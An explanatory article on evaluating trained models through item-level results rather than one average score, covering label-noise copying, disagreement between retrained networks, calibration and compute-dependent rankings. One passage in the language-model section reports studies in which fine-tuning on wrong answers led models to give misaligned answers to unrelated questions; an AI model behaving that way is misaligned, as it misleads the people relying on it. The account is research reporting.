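# Evaluating trained models as functions rather than by a single score

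## What an average score says about a model and what it leaves out

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an exam question, and returns an output, such as a label or an answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine which function it is, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers usually evaluate the model by running it on a separate set of examples, the test set, and reporting the share it gets right. A score of 75% on a benchmark (a public test set with agreed rules for marking) means only that the model got 75% of the examples right.

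A model's accuracy is an average over many results, and very different functions can have the same average. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes a research programme of "understanding models as functions, and not just via single scalars". Its example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which many functions would reach 75% accuracy. Some of these functions fail badly on particular groups of inputs, others on images unlike the training data, and the score doesn't show which function a real training run has produced.

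### The table behind the score

Suppose that a distribution D generates inputs together with their correct answers. A test set is a sample of N such pairs, or items, from D. Let A(x) equal 1 when model A answers item x correctly and 0 when it does not. The model's average score, its accuracy, is then

(A(x₁) + A(x₂) + … + A(x_N)) / N.

The average score estimates the probability that A would be right on a new item from D. It guarantees nothing about items from other sources. Researchers call an item in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not.

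The raw results of an evaluation form a table with a row for each item and a column for each model. Here is a small invented one, with 1 for a right answer:

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Share of models right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
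| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Average score** | 75% | 75% | 75% | |

Models A and B get the same items right. Model C misses two of those items but gets right the two that A and B miss. A leaderboard would show only the bottom row, where all three models have the same average score.

A model's average score is the mean of its column in the table. The studies in the sections below also use the rest of the table's structure. They look along a row to compare many models on one item, compare two columns item by item, or analyze the table as a whole.

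Few such tables are public, although every evaluation produces at least one column. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes the same problem and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. A complete table for those models and items would have about 71 million cells, so the archive fills at most about 15% of them.

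Breaking down a model's results by group can change the verdict on it. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but erred on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. They point out that testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would have raised its score sharply. A score therefore depends on the choice of test items as well as on the model.

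Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, list other assumptions a reader makes by treating accuracy as fitness for use. One is that all mistakes are equally serious. Another is that the input stops mattering once the evaluator has marked the answer, so that missing a pedestrian on the pavement and missing one who is crossing the road each count as one error.

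### How little the average fixes

Take a test of 10,000 items, each marked right or wrong. There are 2^10,000 possible columns. The number of columns with exactly 7,500 ones is the binomial coefficient C(10,000, 7,500), and Stirling's approximation gives its size:

log₂ C(N, pN) ≈ N·H(p) − ½ log₂(2πNp(1 − p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.75, H(p) is about 0.811. The first term is about 8,113 and the correction is about 7, so about 2^8,106 patterns of right and wrong answers have an accuracy of exactly 75%. Recording a column takes 10,000 bits, and someone who knows the score still needs about 8,100 bits to reconstruct it. The column also doesn't show which wrong answers the model gave. If the test has 1,000 possible labels, each of the 2,500 wrong answers could be any of 999 labels, which multiplies the count by about 2^24,900.

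These figures show only what is arithmetically possible. They are not evidence that any two actual models differ, because training does not pick columns at random and nearly every competent network gets the easy photographs right.

Two models that both score 0.75 can differ in correctness on anywhere from none to half of the items. Let b be the share of items that only model A gets right, and c the share that only model B gets right. The items both models get right count equally toward each score, so equal scores mean b = c, and the models differ in correctness on a share 2b of the items. B is wrong on every item counted in b and on only a quarter of all items, so b is at most 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when the models' errors never overlap and is 0 when they fail on the same items. If their errors were independent, b would be 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the models would differ in correctness on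 37.5% of items.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds on the disagreement rate, the share of items on which two models give different answers. For any two error rates e₁ and e₂, it lies between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂, with a ceiling of 100%. On two-way questions, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. With more options, they can also give different wrong answers to the same item, so two models that each score 75% and get the same items right might still disagree on a quarter of all items.

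The lower bound allows two models that are 85% similar to be 15 points apart in accuracy, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes for image classifiers. The upper bound shrinks as models improve, and two models at 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of items. In medicine, the disagreement that remains possible can matter a good deal to one person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines diagnostic models that are equally defensible on overall performance but may give the same patient different diagnoses.

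Real language models fall well inside the permitted range. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question and found that on many benchmarks the variance of A(x) − B(x) was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For two equally accurate models, this variance is the share of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong, because the difference averages zero and equals +1 or −1 only on those questions. At 75% accuracy, that share would be about 19%, half the figure for independent errors. Some of this disagreement is not a lasting difference between the models, because a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Wang found that this variation usually contributes more to the variance than stable differences from question to question do.

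### Seeds, probabilities and resources

A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different functions. An item's pointwise accuracy is therefore the probability, over seeds, that a model from a given training procedure gets that item right. Kaplun and colleagues use the term "global accuracy" for the mean of these probabilities over the test distribution.

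A global accuracy of 75% can arise in two opposite ways. Every run might get the same three quarters of the items right, so changing the seed doesn't affect which items the model passes. Or each item might independently have a 75% chance of being answered correctly on each run, so two runs differ in correctness on 37.5% of items on average.

A classifier also produces a probability for each label. Its final step, the softmax, converts internal scores into these probabilities, which sum to 1, and the label with the highest probability becomes the answer. A correct label counts the same toward accuracy whether its probability is 51% or 99%. Kaplun and colleagues formally define the function's output as the whole set of probabilities, which the label only summarizes.

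Every score also depends on the amount of some resource, such as training time, data, model size, or the attempts and computation available when the model answers. Plotting accuracy against that resource gives a curve, and a published score is one point on it. Each item also has its own curve, which Kaplun and colleagues study as a "learning profile", and it may not rise when the average does.

An evaluator directly sets part of a language model's resources by limiting how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models with much larger limits than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, raising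 it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. The gain was about 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and about the same on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark.

The two large gains each come with a spread of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The models could also submit repeatedly, and any correct submission earned the credit, so these curves could not fall. Still, a reader could not have told from the usual score on Humanity's Last Exam that the curve was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues ask evaluators to report performance as a function of computation.

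Models can also change rank along the curve. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four modest-sized, openly available models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B ranked first of the four, at about 95%. Answers that hit the token limit counted as wrong, so much of the reversal reflects which model finishes sooner. That matters to a user who pays for tokens, but it is a poor guide to which model reasons better.

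Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that between 3% and 19% of items, depending on the model and the benchmark, went from right to wrong under a larger limit, even among answers that the models had completed. They attribute this to overthinking, which is doubtful because the limit was only a cutoff. The models always took the most probable next token, so a completed answer should be the same under any higher limit. Small variations between runs could explain the drops.

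### What a single number is good for

Burnell and colleagues, who want much fuller reporting, grant that an average score is quick to read and makes systems easy to compare. On a large test, it is also precise. Its standard error, the typical error from sampling these items rather than others, is √(p(1 − p)/N) for a score p on N items, which is 0.43 percentage points for a 75% score on 10,000 items. Estimating the pointwise accuracy of each item with close to that precision would take thousands of training runs.

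Average scores are less precise on small tests. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang puts the standard error at 4 points for a model that scores 50% on it. Two such models must differ by about 11 points before a plain comparison of their scores is significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing them problem by problem lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The full table is therefore useful even to someone who only wants to rank models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends routinely publishing standard errors and paired differences. Earlier papers rarely reported such uncertainty. Hutchinson and colleagues found error bars of any kind in 26 of the 195 papers with model evaluations in their sample.

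Average scores are also sometimes available when results on individual items are not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one statistical model to average scores from many benchmarks, because using averages lets it cover a wider range of tasks. One drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would in effect double its weight.

Ranking models by average score has a good record. Hardt (2025) sets out the familiar criticisms of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but argues in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks have driven progress in the field. Rankings of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to resemble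 ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) observe in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks now rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they aim to test similar skills. One cause is that some models have had more preparation for a given test than others, so they propose training every model on the same task data before testing it.

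In the nine cases below, researchers measured something that an average hides: the distribution of a model's outputs, its behaviour on single items, the effect of more training or computation, or its answers over the whole space of inputs. The models range from small image classifiers to recent reasoning models. One of the cases, though, a study of 1,348 models, provides evidence that a single number can predict a great deal.

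## Classifiers that copy the errors in their training labels

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, deliberately put wrong labels into a training set and then looked at where the trained model made errors. They used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes cover six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, but labeled each picture only "animal" or "object". They then changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 30%. Cats make up a tenth of the 50,000 training pictures, so about 1,500 labels, or 3% of the total, were wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a standard image-recognition network, on these pictures until it made no errors on the training set, which meant it reproduced the wrong labels along with the right ones. A model trained to this point is called an interpolating classifier.

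On new pictures, the network labelled roughly 30% of cats as objects, while its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. The training labels did not mark cats as a separate group, since dogs and correctly labelled cats were both labelled "animal".

The real network would score 97% against the correct labels, and so would an imagined classifier that errs on 3% of the pictures in every class. But out of 1,000 new cat pictures, the real network gets about 300 wrong and the imagined one about 30. Out of 9,000 pictures from the other classes, the real network gets almost none wrong and the imagined one about 270. These figures leave out the ordinary mistakes that any real network makes.

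A better classifier than either is possible. Since 70% of cats still carry the label "animal", the best guess for any cat is "animal". A classifier that always gives the most probable label is called Bayes-optimal. The WideResNet's answers look more like random draws from the training labels. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah calculates how much this adds to the error, using the same noise on aeroplanes instead of cats. If new pictures are labelled with the same noise, a Bayes-optimal classifier disagrees with 3% of the labels. A classifier that copies the noise disagrees with 4.2%, because its errors and the new wrong labels often fall on different pictures. The noisy class is a tenth of the data, and within it the copying classifier and the new labels differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

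### Comparing functions through a family of tests

In the ordinary sense, a model generalizes if its error rate on new data is close to its error rate on the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal define a broader notion, distributional generalization, which compares all of the model's behavior on the two sets.

1. Pick a random training input x and record the pair (x, f(x)), where f(x) is the label the model gives. The distribution of such pairs is the train distribution.
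2. Do the same with new inputs to get the test distribution.
3. Choose a test function T, which assigns each pair a number between 0 and 1, and find its average under each distribution.
4. Repeat this for every T in a chosen family 𝒯, and take the largest gap between the two averages.

In symbols, the distance between distributions P and Q is

d(P, Q) = sup over T in 𝒯 of |E_P[T] − E_Q[T]|.

The model generalizes distributionally with respect to 𝒯 if this distance is small. If 𝒯 contains only the function that equals 1 when the model's label is wrong and 0 otherwise, the distance is the gap between training error and test error, which is the ordinary notion of generalization. If 𝒯 contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible pairs.

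The two cat classifiers show how much the measured distance from the training data depends on the family of test functions. Suppose the test functions depend only on a picture's CIFAR-10 class and the label it receives. In the training data, 3% of all pictures are cats labelled "object", 7% are cats labelled "animal", and each of the other nine classes contributes 10%, all correctly labelled. A perfect copier gives the same figures on new pictures, so its distance is 0. The classifier that errs equally often in every class mislabels 0.3% of all pictures in each class and correctly labels 9.7%. Its total variation distance is (2.7 + 2.7 + 9 × 0.6)/2 = 5.4 percentage points. If the error rate is the only test function, both distances are 0.

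An interpolating classifier gives every training input its training label, so its train distribution is the distribution of the labelled data. If it also generalizes distributionally, its answers on new inputs resemble the training labels, including the mistakes.

### Which groups the errors follow

The match cannot hold for every test function, because the network won't reproduce errors that depend on a detail it cannot detect, such as a dog's age. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore restrict the test functions to those that depend on the input only through a feature L, which sorts inputs into groups.

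A feature sorts inputs into groups, and it is distinguishable if the same kind of classifier could learn to predict those groups. To test this, one replaces each training item's label with its group, trains a new classifier on n such items, and checks whether it predicts the right group for a new input with probability at least 1 − ε. Whether a feature is distinguishable depends on the type of model, the amount of data and the distribution of inputs, but not on the original labels.

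The feature calibration conjecture is that, for natural distributions and interpolating classifiers, the distributions of (L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y) are within total variation distance ε for every distinguishable feature L. Here y is the label as it occurs in the data, including noise. The conjecture covers any L that a classifier of the same type as f could learn from the same amount of data, even though f is never trained on L.

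The conjecture sets a surprisingly loose bound in the cat experiment. The WideResNet gets about 4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, so ε is about 0.04 when the feature is the ten classes. A classifier unaffected by the noise would be only 0.03 away from the noisy labels, so it would also satisfy the conjecture for that feature. A narrower feature, such as "cat or not", may have a smaller ε. The measured result is still closer to the noisy labels than the ten-class bound requires, and experiments with more noise are a stricter test of the conjecture.

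### The evidence from images and tables

In one experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal corrupted the labels of all ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each class, they chose two other classes at random. Each picture kept its own label with probability 50%, took the label of one of those classes with probability 20%, and took the label of the other with probability 30%. A classifier that always gave the original label would disagree with about half of the training labels. A WideResNet trained on the corrupted labels closely reproduced the whole table of errors on the test set, including which pairs of classes were never confused.

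They also relabelled aeroplanes as cars with a probability p, varied from 0 to 1. A Bayes-optimal classifier would label no aeroplanes as cars when p is below one half and all of them as cars when p is above it. The share of aeroplanes that the network labelled as cars rose roughly in line with p. Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no splits, copied structured noise in the same way on a DNA-sequence task.

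The simplest feature puts all inputs in one group. Feature calibration then requires only that the classifier give each label about as often as it occurs in the data. Nakkiran and Bansal made CIFAR-10 unbalanced, so that the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest, and trained several kinds of classifier on it. The classifiers' test errors ranged from 9% to 41%, yet they all gave the labels in roughly the same proportions as the data. This is a weak test, since random guesses in the right proportions would also pass it.

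Two further experiments involve no added noise. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a network learned to predict whether annotators had marked a face as attractive, and was wrong about 20% of the time. Yet among people with blond hair, with glasses or with heavy makeup, it marked about the same proportion as attractive as the annotators had, although this training included no labels for those attributes.

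The other experiment used existing ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has 116 breeds of dog, and 22.4% of its dogs are terriers.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 classes | Accuracy on "dog or not" | Share of dogs labelled as terriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-8 | 46.4% | 97.2% | 19.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| BagNet-32 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 21.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 99.3% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 99.6% | 22.9% |

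AlexNet is wrong about whether a dog is a terrier for about 9% of dogs. It misses some terriers and mistakes a nearly equal number of other dogs for terriers, so the total number it labels as terriers is nearly right. Many ordinary classifiers' errors would partly cancel in this way, so this result is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with corrupted labels.

### A proof for nearest neighbours

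Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture, up to a small extra term, for the nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier stores the training set and gives a new input x the label of the closest stored input, x̂.

Suppose that L is distinguishable for this classifier. If the classifier were trained on group names, it would output L(x̂) for x, so x and x̂ must be in the same group except with probability ε. Replacing L(x) with L(x̂) in the pair (L(x), f(x)) therefore changes the pair's distribution by at most ε. The new pair consists of the group and training label of x̂.

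The proof then assumes that the distribution of a random new input's nearest neighbour is within a distance δ of the distribution of a random input. The pair for x̂ is then within δ of an ordinary labelled example, (L(x), y). The two distances add, so the classifier's answers match the data to within ε + δ. In the cat example, the nearest neighbour of a new cat is almost always another cat, and 30% of the training cats are labelled "object".

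The proof makes no assumption about the number of dimensions or how smoothly the labels vary, but it fails if some kinds of input turn up as neighbours much more often than they occur in the data. It does not directly cover neural networks, though Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that networks rely on nearby training examples in a similar way.

### Where copying fails

A network copies label noise only after it has learned that noise. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training the WideResNet early, it had not yet learned to label 30% of the cats in its training set as objects, and it did not label new cats that way at that rate either. Feature calibration fails here, but distributional generalization may still hold. In a related experiment, they tracked a network's errors on the training and test sets throughout training, and the two error patterns stayed close as the noise gradually appeared in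 both.

The network must also be able to tell the groups apart. A plain fully connected network misclassifies about 37% of CIFAR-10 images. Because it confuses cats with dogs even when trained on correct labels, it does not reproduce label noise that affects only cats. It can separate animals from objects with about 8% error, so the conjecture still applies to it at that coarser level.

Both failures fall outside the conditions of the conjecture. Ensembles, which combine several classifiers by vote, are a more serious problem for it. If three classifiers each independently label a given cat an object with probability 0.3, the majority does so with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, the figure in the Alignment Newsletter. With eleven classifiers, the probability falls to about 8%. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles of networks and of decision trees behaved much more like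 Bayes-optimal classifiers than their members did. An ensemble of interpolating networks trained on the same data also fits every training label, so it is a counterexample to the conjecture as worded.

The success of voting suggests that retrained classifiers make their copied errors on different items, because voting would not help if they all mislabelled the same cats. Nakkiran and Bansal tested this more directly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by relabelling zeros as ones with probability 40% and training 100 classifiers on random subsets. For each test digit, they compared the distribution of the classifiers' answers with the true label probabilities, and the total variation distance averaged 0.036. This average does not show that individual zeros follow the 40% rate, because only about a tenth of the digits are zeros, and classifiers that ignored the noise entirely would average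 about 0.04.

Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge that they have not specified which distributions count as "natural" or exactly which classifiers the conjecture covers. Some of their kernel classifiers, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, deviated from the conjecture. Until someone specifies the distributions and classifiers, it is hard to say what result would refute it.

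How close AlexNet is to the data also depends on which test functions the evaluator allows. AlexNet comes within 1.5 percentage points of the right share of terriers among dogs. But the test function that equals 1 when a picture has its correct label averages 100% on the correctly labelled data and 56.5% on AlexNet's answers, a gap of 43.5 points.

Another of Nakkiran and Bansal's test functions leads to their agreement conjecture, that a classifier's accuracy is close to the rate at which it agrees with another trained independently in the same way. They also used a whole training run as a test. They trained a "teacher" network on n CIFAR-10 pictures, had it label k new ones, and trained a "student" on those labels. As long as k was at most half of n, the student did about as well as one trained on the true labels, even though some of the teacher's labels were wrong. When k was much larger,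 the two students' performance began to differ.

### Later theory and a counterexample

Much of the earlier theory of interpolating classifiers concerned "benign overfitting", in which a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still approaches Bayes-optimal performance as its training set grows. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon, Nakkiran and colleagues argued that real networks usually behave differently. They called overfitting catastrophic if the classifier ends up no better than random guessing, and tempered if its error settles between that level and the Bayes-optimal one.

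Mallinar and colleagues trained WideResNets to zero training error on pictures of animals and vehicles, with different amounts of label noise. Larger training sets did not remove the harm, as the test error settled at a level that depended on the noise. On pictures of house numbers, networks whose training was stopped at the best moment came close to zero error despite the noise. Plotted against the share of flipped labels, the error of the fully trained classifiers approached a line with slope one, so each extra percentage point of noise added about one point of error. Copying the errors in the training labels would produce exactly that line, but Mallinar and colleagues noted that no theory yet explained it. They derived the three regimes only for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide networks, where the slope is generally not one.

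*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* reconciles these results with the earlier proofs by noting that many of the proofs let the number of input dimensions grow with the amount of data, whereas a real task has a fixed number. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) later proved tempered overfitting for the smallest neural networks that fit the training data and for random networks that fit it. That result limits the total error but does not establish that the errors stay in the groups with the wrong labels.

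A classifier that interpolates, or fits its training labels exactly, must store all of their noise, but that noise may barely affect its answers on new inputs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) makes this distinction and compares five learning methods on an artificial task with one informative feature, 16 irrelevant ones, and labels that are wrong 10% or 20% of the time. All five fit the training labels almost perfectly. Their error above the Bayes-optimal level was 0.131 for a single decision tree, 0.125 for nearest neighbour, 0.064 for gradient boosting (a sequence of small trees that correct one another), 0.005 for a random forest (an ensemble of trees), and 0.001 for a method that Nikolaou constructed. A classifier that copied this noise perfectly would have an excess error of 0.10.

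The constructed method stores the training examples and, for any input among them, returns the stored label, right or wrong. For every other input, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. It could easily learn that feature, so feature calibration implies that it should copy the noise on new inputs, but it copies almost none. This example contradicts the conjecture unless the word "natural" excludes it, on the grounds that nobody trains classifiers this way. But random forests are in common use, and they also copy very little of the noise.

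Copying can also be useful. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) treats distributional generalization as a property to aim for, because developers can then trust that what they measure on the training set will hold on new data. It uses differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, to guarantee this property. The guarantee is weak for very small groups.

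### Language models

Unlike these classifiers, language models usually do not fit their training data exactly, and they can give different answers to the same question. The closest parallel to the cat experiment is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), which trained small models on a mixture of correct and incorrect mathematics. When the errors formed one coherent false system, the models' preferences followed its frequency. They preferred the false version in 72% of pairs when 60% of the examples were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Random errors had a different effect. These percentages are not directly comparable to the 30% of cats, because a model that gave the false answer a probability of 60% on every problem would prefer it in every pair.

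Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a related property, calibration. They drew 50 answers to each question from a language model, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time. Ordinary calibration is a special case of the 2020 idea, with inputs grouped by the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration often broke down after further training on human preferences or rewards. On mathematics, it also often broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering.

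Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the training objective. If a model were 70% confident on questions that it got right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce its training loss. A base model should already have learned such an easy correction, provided it can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It often cannot tell this before working through a long problem. This explanation does not require the model to memorize anything, so it does not account for copied label errors.

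Training a language model on wrong answers can also affect its answers to unrelated questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on incorrect answers and then asked them unrelated questions. The models gave misaligned answers to 4% of these questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most clearly wrong dataset. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found an effect in GPT-4o with as little as 10% incorrect data. Feature calibration doesn't cover these results, because the new questions come from a different source than the training examples.

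The two studies appear to disagree about which errors are most harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, misalignment rose with how strongly the model believed the training answer was false. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, subtly incorrect data tended to do more harm than obviously incorrect data when most examples were wrong.

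## Networks trained again with a different random seed

Suppose two runs of the same training recipe each get half the items right on a ten-way test. With these accuracies, the two networks could agree on every item or on none. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they would agree on about 28% of items. Nakkiran and Bansal's agreement conjecture is that two such networks agree with each other roughly as often as each is right, which here would be about 50% of items.

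To test the conjecture, they trained the same kind of classifier on each of two training sets with no items in common and compared the answers on new inputs. The agreement rate was close to the accuracy for ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The two were also close for decision trees on 92 small tasks, and even for classifiers with high error. Some kernel classifiers deviated a little.

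The conjecture is another case of distributional generalization. The relevant test function equals 1 when a label matches the first network's answer and 0 otherwise. Its average on correctly labelled data is the first network's accuracy, and its average on the second network's answers is the agreement rate. The conjecture is that these two averages are approximately equal.

Nakkiran and Bansal checked individual items and found that two runs disagreed with each other more often than a single run was wrong on many items, and less often on many others. These differences cancelled out only in the average. This rules out the explanation that every run gets the easy items right and guesses at random on the hard ones. A random guess matches another random guess as often as it matches the correct label, so under that explanation agreement would equal accuracy on every item.

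### The same data and a new seed

Networks trained on the same pictures might be expected to make mostly the same mistakes. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that they disagree nearly as much as networks trained on different pictures. These are their averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a fifth of the usual number:

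| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The last two rows correspond to changing the random seed. Jiang and colleagues also varied the networks' width, depth and batch size (the number of pictures per training step). When both runs used the same training data, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Even small changes in error between settings were matched by changes in the disagreement rate. A developer could therefore train a network twice, run both versions on unlabelled inputs, and use their disagreement rate to estimate the error.

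### Why calibration makes disagreement equal error

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match to calibration. The ensemble of networks trained with every possible seed is calibrated if the share of networks that give an answer equals how often that answer is correct. For example, among all pictures that 90% of the networks label "cat", 90% should be cats.

Consider a test with only cats and dogs, and take the pictures on which 90% of runs vote "cat" and 10% vote "dog".

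- Two random runs disagree on such a picture if one votes "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- By calibration, 90% of these pictures are cats, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability 0.1. The other 10% are dogs, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability 0.9. The average error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Disagreement and error are equal across the group, but they differ on every picture in it. Disagreement is 18% on every picture, while error is 10% on each cat and 90% on each dog. This accounts for the imbalance on single pictures that rules out the easy-and-hard explanation.

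The argument extends to any number of labels. Let q_k(x) be the share of runs that give label k to item x, and let y be the correct label.

1. Two independent runs agree on x with probability Σ_k q_k(x)², so the expected agreement rate is Σ_k E[q_k(x)²], where E is the average over items.
2. A single run is right on x with probability q_y(x). The expected accuracy is therefore Σ_k E[q_k(x) · 1{y = k}], where 1{y = k} equals 1 if the correct label is k and 0 otherwise.
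3. If the ensemble is calibrated for every label, then among items with q_k(x) = q, a share q have the correct label k. Replacing 1{y = k} with q_k(x) leaves the average unchanged, and the expected accuracy becomes Σ_k E[q_k(x)²], the expected agreement rate.

The proof assumes only calibration on the test items, whatever the kind of model, the source of the randomness or the origin of the items. On a test with two possible answers, exactly one network is right whenever the two disagree, so the result implies that each network shares half of its errors with the other.

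If calibration is only approximate, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error, as Jiang and colleagues define it. This calibration error was 0.04 to 0.05 for runs trained on different pictures and about 0.10 for runs trained on the same pictures. The actual gaps were about 0.01 and 0.03, respectively, so the bound is loose, but the gap was larger where the calibration error was larger.

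The theorem explains the match by the calibration of ensembles over seeds, but Jiang and colleagues do not prove that these ensembles should be calibrated. They also point out that checking calibration requires labelled test data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The theorem concerns an average over all seeds, yet one pair of runs usually gives a good estimate. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising because the votes of only two runs are badly calibrated.

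### One changed bit

Almost any change to a training run produces this much disagreement. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 while varying one source of randomness at a time. New starting weights, a new data order and new random crops of the pictures each produced a disagreement rate of 10.6% or 10.7% between networks with an error of about 10%. Rounding differences in cuDNN, a software library for fast computation on graphics chips, produced 10.5%. Two runs with the same random seed can therefore produce different functions unless the software is also deterministic.

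They then held everything constant except for one starting weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer can represent. For example, a weight of −0.0066514308 would become −0.0066514313. The disagreement rate was again 10.6%. In the pair of runs they followed closely, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three, but the two networks were about equally accurate at the end of training. A one-bit change left all the answers of linear models the same, but a single hidden layer was enough to cause the instability.

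Agreement did not match accuracy in all of these experiments. Summers and Dinneen trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which were wrong on 28.1% of pictures but disagreed with one another on only 20.7%. Using the disagreement rate as an estimate of the error would therefore overstate accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The theorem implies that the votes of these runs cannot be well calibrated, because the runs agree with one another more often than they are right.

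The equality between disagreement and error fails even more clearly for ensembles. When Summers and Dinneen compared ensembles that each averaged the outputs of 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the disagreement rate fell to 2.0%. The accuracy gains they report for larger ensembles imply that the error is still above 6%. Averaging makes answers more consistent across retraining, but the ensembles still agree on many wrong answers.

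### Lucky seeds

If a new seed changes the answers to a tenth of the items, it might also produce a better or worse model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this by training a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With the longest training, 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some runs scored above 95%.

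A developer might train many times and keep the best run. To measure how much this helps, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

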